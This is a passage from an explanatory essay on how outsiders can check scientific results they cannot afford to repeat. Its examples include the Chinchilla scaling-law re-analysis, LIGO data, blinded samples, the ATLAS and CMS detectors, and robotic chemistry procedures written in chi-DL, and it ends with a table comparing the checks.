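| Epoch AI | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2085.43 | 0.3658 | 72 billion parameters, 1.3 trillion tokens |

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, a choice that DeepMind based on two other methods in the same paper. Epoch AI's version agrees with that choice, but DeepMind's printed constants do not. Rounding explains only part of the mismatch, since DeepMind's own calculation with unrounded constants had given about 40 billion parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues also found that DeepMind's stated margins of error were so small that they would have required over 600,000 training runs. One of DeepMind's researchers later said that the fitting program had stopped too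 early. As in the A-Lab case, outsiders found a mistake using only a figure.

But a re-analysis can't show which formula is right for much larger models. For a model with a trillion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens, the printed formula predicts a loss of 1.80 and Epoch AI's predicts 1.88. Training such a model would be a severe test, because Epoch AI's formula puts the loss above 1.8172 for a model of any size. It would take about 200 times as much computation as training Chinchilla. If each chip performs 400 trillion operations per second and costs $2 an hour, the run would cost about $170 million.

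Even a company with that much money could not test these constants exactly, because they depend on the training text, which DeepMind did not release. The company could use different text to check whether the formula has the right mathematical form. Similarly, the perovskite formula's cutoff is meaningful only with the original table of radii.

*Can Language Models Discover Scaling Laws?* (Lin et al., 2025) reported that an AI agent had found formulas that predicted larger runs more accurately than those people had proposed. The agent worked from existing experimental results, and the test used held-out results from the same collection, so it was not a replication.

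*SLDBench v2* (2026) makes the task more realistic by having agents choose which experimental results to see. Each experiment's recorded cost comes out of the agent's budget, but nobody trains any new models. Eight agent systems had median R² scores between 0.72 and 0.75 when all the results were available from the start, and between 0.24 and 0.57 when they had to choose. *SLDBench v2* treats this drop as evidence that agents are poor at planning experiments, but some of it may be because they had less data. The scores also come from 30 scenarios selected because an ordinary power law fitted them badly, so agents might do better on typical ones.

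Training the models in those 30 scenarios took at least 1.09 × 10²³ operations, about a fifth of what Chinchilla needed. An agent's formula could do well on all 30 and still fail for the largest models. Only a few firms have enough computing power to test this, and they may have commercial reasons not to publish the results.

### Why outsiders cannot repeat a result

Cost is the main obstacle to replicating scaling laws, and it depends mostly on the conditions a laboratory wants to test. Even a short formula can require an extremely expensive experiment. Testing the same formula on small models costs much less, but rival formulas are most likely to make similar predictions for small models.

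Unusual equipment is often less of a barrier to replication than it seems. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that A-Lab's speed depends on Berkeley's data systems and supercomputers, which few laboratories could match. A chemist can make one of A-Lab's compounds without them, but to test the claimed success rate, another group would have to run a similar system on a similar set of targets. Even then, the comparison would be rough, because A-Lab had only 57 targets and random variation alone means its true rate could be anywhere between about 50 and 76 per cent.

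Other laboratories may be unable to test a published equation if the details needed to use it are secret. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth as much computing power. It gives the general form of the equation but not the constants. The graph shows computing power only as a fraction of the amount used for GPT-4, which OpenAI did not disclose. Readers can see that the curve fits the plotted points, but they cannot use it to make predictions.

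Other obstacles are accidental. Robots can record every instruction they receive, which should make their procedures easier to copy than a person's. But in the TEMPO project, people made small corrections to the procedures before the experiments began, and a tester would need to know them. A robot may also keep something constant that nobody thinks to report, such as the shaking speed that mattered in the four-laboratory catalyst study.

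A machine can also run experiments so quickly that outsiders may be able to repeat any one of them but not all. Leeman and colleagues note that Google DeepMind has predicted up to 2.2 million new crystals. At A-Lab's rate of 58 targets in 17 days, it would take nearly 1,800 years to try to make them all. Re-analysis is slow too. A-Lab's experiments took 17 days, but its critics took about three months to publish their examination of the results, and the correction appeared more than two years after the original paper.

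## Ways to check a result that outsiders cannot repeat

A laboratory that cannot repeat an experiment can often still check part of it. Its staff can examine the proposer's records, measure the proposer's samples, set a blind test, or work out a consequence of the equation that they have the means to measure. If they have their own robot, they may be able to run the proposer's procedure as computer code. These checks guard against different errors, and some are easy for a dishonest proposer to defeat.

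### Raw data and instrument logs

The simplest request is for the original data. A-Lab's critics had to trace X-ray patterns from published figures. They could have fitted the patterns properly if they had had the original data files.

LIGO, the project that detected gravitational waves in 2015, put the data from its two detectors online. In 2017, James Creswell and colleagues in Copenhagen reported that the leftover noise in the two detectors was correlated, which suggested that LIGO had not fully separated the signal from the noise. In 2018, Alex Nielsen and colleagues, some of whom had worked in LIGO, analyzed the same data with their own code and found no such correlation once they had subtracted the signal. Both groups could do this work without a detector of their own, but they could not have ruled out every fault in LIGO's detectors because they relied on its recordings.

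Asking for raw data also makes fraud harder. In 2002, physicists noticed that graphs published by Jan Hendrik Schön of Bell Labs, supposedly from different experiments, contained identical noise. A more careful forger would have generated new noise for each graph. Other laboratories had already failed to repeat his results. Investigators asked Schön for his original files and found that he had deleted most of them and kept no proper notebooks.

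A log of everything the machines did can reveal failed runs, repeated steps and unreported samples, whereas data files contain only the measurements that somebody kept. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format for such logs. Each entry would identify the experiment, the command, the device, the earlier events that led to it and any human override. The log would distinguish commands a device had accepted from those it had completed, so that a reader could tell whether a furnace had finished heating. It would also record differences between the instruments' clocks, because if the furnace's clock ran three minutes fast, a measurement made just after heating could appear to come before it.

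Outsiders could replay an experiment in three ways. A dry run would check only that the commands were valid and safe. A simulated replay would send the commands to a software model of the laboratory. A hardware replay would send approved commands to real machines, and it is the only one of the three that would produce new measurements.

Most of this does not exist yet. Zhang and colleagues have built software to control devices and a basic log of commands, device events and raw signals. They have not yet shown that anyone can reconstruct a whole experiment from the log, and they acknowledge that it is not secure against someone with privileged access to the system. A common remedy is to include a hash of the previous entry in each new one and publish the latest hash regularly, so that outsiders can detect later changes.

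However, even a perfect log can show that a robot added nickel oxide when the bottle contained something else. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls a laboratory's actions verifiable if, among other things, the laboratory records them in a form that people can audit and repeat. An experiment can be verifiable by this definition and still give the wrong answer.

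*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a two-year roadmap from 28 researchers, argues that verifying discoveries is now harder than producing them. The researchers want laboratories to keep signed, unalterable records of each run, including the plan, the versions of the data and models, and any human approvals. They also warn that instruments increasingly filter data during collection. Nobody can re-examine a discarded signal, so they want laboratories to record what the software removed and why.

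The roadmap recommends these measures but does not test them. It also rates progress on 14 goals that the group set a year earlier. None is complete, six are partly met, seven are still open, and the group has rewritten one. The new first-year goals include checking results throughout an experiment and creating a benchmark for reproducibility.

### Samples measured elsewhere

Ferreira da Silva and colleagues also recommend checking high-consequence actions against measurements that the AI system does not control. One way to get such measurements is to send samples to another laboratory.

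In 2005, the South Korean biologist Hwang Woo-suk claimed to have produced patient-matched stem cells from cloned human embryos. Few laboratories could try to repeat this, because it required a large supply of human eggs. When Seoul National University investigated, DNA tests showed that the cells did not match the patients. The investigators also tested Snuppy, a dog that Hwang's team claimed to have cloned, and confirmed that he was a clone.

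An outside laboratory can measure a sample correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion if someone has tampered with it. In the 1990s, the Canadian mining company Bre-X sent crushed rock from Indonesia to a commercial laboratory, which detected gold that somebody had added after drilling. The fraud became public in 1997, after another company drilled holes beside Bre-X's and found almost no gold.

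Testers should therefore choose the samples themselves if they can. To test an equation relating a material's strength to its composition, they might ask for ten compositions spread across the range the equation is claimed to cover and pick pieces at random from each batch. The results would show whether the equation described those samples, but not whether anyone else could make the material.

### Blinded samples and secret conditions

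In 1903, the French physicist René Blondlot reported a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. He detected them by watching for faint changes in brightness. Some French scientists saw the effect too, but many physicists elsewhere could not. In 1904, the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's laboratory and secretly removed a prism that the experiment needed. The experimenters did not notice in the dark and went on reporting the same results.

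Outsiders could test a machine-run laboratory by sending it coded vials, some with deliberately misleading labels. Results calculated from the formula instead of measured would match the labels rather than the contents. Suppose 10 of 20 coded vials contain a new compound and the other 10 a similar-looking one. Even if the laboratory knows there are ten of each, it has a 1 in 184,756 chance of sorting them all correctly by guessing.

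Conditions such as temperature are harder to hide, because the proposer has to know them to run the experiment. A dishonest proposer could report the formula's prediction without measuring anything, so the tester would need to be present or control the instrument. CASP avoids this problem because outside laboratories make the measurements.

The tester has to include a reference material with a known value to detect an instrument that reads 4 per cent high for every vial, because blinding does not reveal that error.

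### Two teams at one machine

Some experiments need a machine so expensive that only one exists. In 2012, physicists discovered the Higgs boson at the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva in which protons collide. No other laboratory could have repeated the experiment, but the collider had two general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS, at different points on the ring, each run by a separate team of about 3,000 people. The detectors had different magnets and measured photon energy with different materials, and each team did its own analysis. Both teams settled their main selection rules before looking at the new data in the region where they expected a signal.

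In their papers that year, ATLAS gave the particle's mass as 126.0 ± 0.6 GeV (a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass) and CMS gave it as 125.3 ± 0.6. The difference is within their combined uncertainty of about 0.9. A faulty cable or a bug in one team's code could not have produced a matching signal in the other detector.

However, the two teams used the same beams, compared their data with many of the same theoretical calculations, and shared some simulation software. Both also had to discard almost all the collisions immediately, saving only a few hundred events per second out of about 20 million beam crossings. If both teams' filters had missed something, nobody could have recovered it from the saved data.

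Two teams can also agree by chance. In December 2015, ATLAS and CMS both reported slightly more pairs of photons than expected at around 750 GeV. Neither result met the usual standard for a discovery, but theorists wrote hundreds of papers about a possible new particle. The excess disappeared when the teams collected more data in 2016.

A second team helped correct a mistake at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy. In 2011, the OPERA team reported that neutrinos from CERN had travelled faster than light. In 2012, the team running ICARUS, another detector at Gran Sasso, timed neutrinos from the same beam and found a speed consistent with that of light. By then, the OPERA team had found a badly connected optical cable that affected its timing.

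### A cheaper consequence of the same equation

Testers can sometimes avoid an expensive experiment by working out something else that the equation implies. For example, testing the Chinchilla scaling law, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, on a trillion-parameter model would cost about $170 million. But the law also implies a best balance between model size, N, and training text, D, for a fixed number of training operations, C ≈ 6ND. The loss is lowest when

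αA/N^α = βB/D^β,

because at that point a small change in the model's size gains nothing. Substituting D = C/(6N) shows that the best N is proportional to C^(β/(α+β)).

This exponent is 0.45 with DeepMind's printed constants and 0.51 with Epoch AI's. For 10¹⁸ operations, both sets of constants give a best model size of about 81 million parameters. For 10²¹ operations, DeepMind's constants give 1.8 billion and Epoch AI's give 2.8 billion. A tester could train ten models of different sizes with 10²¹ operations each and see which had the lowest loss. At the prices used in the earlier estimate, this would cost about $14,000.

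The measurement would need care because the loss changes very little near the best size. According to Epoch AI's version, the losses at 1.8 and 2.8 billion parameters differ by only about 0.005. The tester would have to fit a curve through all ten results and repeat some runs to measure the random variation. Different training text might also change the answer. The test would not check E, which largely determines the loss of very large models, or show that the pattern continues at larger scales.

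### Procedures that another robot can run

A written chemical procedure often leaves details to the reader's judgement. A chemist who reads "dissolve in a minimal amount of solvent" has to decide how much to add. A robot needs exact instructions, and if they are in a standard format, another laboratory's robot can follow them too.

Leroy Cronin's group at the University of Glasgow has developed such a format for chemistry. *Organic synthesis in a modular robotic system* (2019) describes how the group's programming language controlled a robot that made three drugs, including sildenafil (Viagra). In *A universal system for digitization and automatic execution* (2020), Mehr, Craven and colleagues used software to convert published procedures into code that did not depend on a particular robot.

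The programming language χDL describes a procedure as a series of steps such as "add", "stir" and "wait", with the chemicals, amounts and containers for each. Software for each robot translates these steps into movements. To add a liquid, one robot might run a pump, and another might fill and empty a pipette several times. In *Universal chemical programming language for robotic synthesis repeatability*, Rauschen, Guy and colleagues (2024) report that a typical reaction took about 50 lines of code.

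They tested the language in Glasgow and at Jason Hein's laboratory at the University of British Columbia in Vancouver, using seven reactions and four robots. Two of the robots were Chemputers, modular machines that Cronin's group designed. The others were a robot arm and a commercial pipetting robot. The table gives the yields for the reactions where the article reports figures from both laboratories. Yield is the amount of product collected as a percentage of the theoretical maximum.

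| Product | First laboratory | Second laboratory | Procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbene precursor, first two steps | Vancouver, 45% | Glasgow, 88% | Glasgow changed it |
| Carbene precursor, last step | Vancouver, 82% | Glasgow, 47% | Glasgow changed it |
| Protected boronic acid, original version | Vancouver, 59% | Glasgow, 59% | Same reaction settings |
| Protected boronic acid, improved version | Glasgow, 71% | Vancouver, 72% | No change reported |
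| Boronic acid ester | Glasgow, 78% | Vancouver, 72% | No change reported |

In the boronic acid work, Glasgow matched Vancouver's yield on the first attempt. The code also helped Glasgow notice that Vancouver's drying method was losing product, a detail that the usual phrase "dried using sodium sulphate" would have left out. Glasgow replaced the drying flask with a cartridge, which raised the yield, and Vancouver then obtained almost the same improved result.

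The carbene precursor is a less direct test, because Glasgow automated some steps that people in Vancouver did by hand. Rauschen and colleagues attribute the different yields to the two laboratories' methods of crystallisation. χDL required fixed volumes of solvent, so the robot could not adjust the amount as a chemist would. The yields differed by almost a factor of two at each stage, but comparing only the overall yields would hide this, because multiplying the stages gives 37 per cent for Vancouver and 41 per cent for Glasgow.

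In another test, the robot arm in Vancouver converted 83 per cent of the starting material into an amide. The Chemputer there converted all of it, and the one in Glasgow gave a 93 per cent yield after purification. The pipetting robot then used the same procedure to make amides from five starting chemicals.

Rauschen and colleagues conclude that yields and purities were "excellently repeated", which seems fair for the boronic acid but too broad for the whole study. The article gives a single yield for each laboratory, with no estimate of how much it would vary from run to run, so it is unclear whether 78 and 72 per cent differ by more than chance. The team had also chosen reliable, well-known chemistry for its first test. None of the experiments tested an equation, although a laboratory could use the same approach to collect data for one.

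Even when two laboratories follow the same procedure, their chemicals and machines may behave differently. Rauschen and colleagues write that the second laboratory has to check that its starting materials and solvents are as pure as the first laboratory's. Chen and colleagues point out that instruments drift and chemicals vary from batch to batch. A procedure may also need more detail than its authors expect, as in the catalyst study where stirring mattered.

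It can also be unclear what counts as the same procedure if the robot changes its actions during an experiment. Leonov, Hammer and Cronin (2024) describe a Chemputer that uses sensor readings to monitor and correct a reaction as it runs. Two robots could follow the same rules but heat their mixtures for different lengths of time, so testers would need the logs as well as the code. In Rauschen and colleagues' study, Vancouver's robot sampled the boronic acid mixture every 10 minutes to determine when to stop. The team then put a fixed heating time into the procedure it sent to Glasgow. Glasgow therefore tested the recipe but not the method used to choose the heating time.

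People without robots may be able to pay someone else to run the code. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe cloud laboratories, where customers submit experiments over the internet and robots and technicians carry them out. This check is most useful if the cloud laboratory has no connection with the proposer.

### Five laboratories searching for laser materials

In 2024, researchers reported using an AI system to coordinate a search for organic laser materials, carbon-based molecules that amplify light in some lasers. The search involved laboratories in Toronto, Vancouver, Illinois, Glasgow and Fukuoka, according to eeNews Europe. Chemistry World reported that the system searched more than 150,000 possible molecules and revised its list of promising ones whenever a laboratory sent in a result. The project found 21 molecules that amplified light better than the previous best.

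eeNews Europe writes that the system allowed "rapid replication of experimental findings". But Chemistry World reports that it helped the laboratories avoid duplicating each other's results, which is almost the opposite. The project mainly divided up the work. One laboratory might make part of a molecule and ship it to another for further synthesis and measurement, so a successful result showed that the stages worked together, not that two laboratories had independently obtained the same answer.

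The project's 2023 preprint, *Delocalized, Asynchronous, Closed-Loop Discovery of Organic Laser Emitters*, reports a further check in which the researchers made larger amounts of material and confirmed its performance in a thin-film device. This test was closer to the intended use than the earlier measurements, but members of the same project did it.

The laser project also overlaps with the χDL trial, since Cronin, Hein and Mason Guy are authors of both papers. Martin Burke, another author of the laser paper, leads the group that supplied a key chemical for the χDL trial. Together, the two studies show that laboratories can share robotic work over long distances, but neither shows what happens when an unconnected group tries to repeat the work.

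### Would a second robot make the same mistakes?

Two robots that run the same software may share its mistakes. Suppose the software uses the wrong density for a liquid, so two Chemputers both add 10 per cent too little. They might get the same yield, but the constant in a formula based on those results would be wrong for a chemist who measured the liquid correctly.

Shared software is a good reason not to count two robots as fully independent, but independence also depends on other things. In the χDL trial, the laboratories had different operators and measuring instruments, including chromatography machines from different manufacturers. The robot arm also needed its own translation software. Agreement between the laboratories could therefore rule out many slips by one operator or faults in one machine. But the laboratories worked together, shared the procedure and used at least one chemical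 from the same outside group, so a problem with any of these could have affected both.

Testers can keep the shared procedure and still make the comparison more independent by buying chemicals from another supplier, checking the pumps by weighing the liquid they deliver, and writing their own analysis code. A chemist can also follow the steps by hand, since χDL procedures can be printed as ordinary text. If the chemist gets the same result as the robots, a fault in the robots' software becomes a much less likely explanation. To test an equation, a laboratory should eventually change the procedure too, as with the plant-growing kits.

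If both laboratories use the same AI system to interpret their results, using different pumps and chemicals will not correct its biases. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence* that AI agents built on the same kind of model and using the same evidence can reach a false consensus. The paper does not measure how often this happens in laboratories. As a simple precaution, the second group can analyse its data without that AI system before seeing the first group's conclusions.

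### Comparing the checks

| Method | What it needs from the proposer | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data and logs | Original files and a record of every run | Analysis mistakes, unreported failures, careless fabrication | Instrument faults, mislabelled chemicals, skilled forgery |
| Samples measured elsewhere | Samples, preferably chosen by the tester | Faults in the proposer's instruments, false claims about the samples | Tampering before the tester receives them, whether others can make the material |
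| Blind tests | Access to the laboratory or its measuring service | Wishful readings, results calculated from the formula | Constant instrument errors without a reference sample, variables nobody changed |
| Two teams at one facility | A second instrument and a team free to disagree | Faults in one instrument or analysis | Errors in shared equipment or theory, chance agreement |
| A cheaper consequence | The equation, its constants and its domain | Versions of the equation that predict something different | Other parts of the equation, behaviour under the expensive conditions |
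| Portable procedures | Complete code and details of the chemicals and equipment | Ambiguous instructions, operators' slips, faults in one robot | Errors in the procedure, shared software or shared materials |
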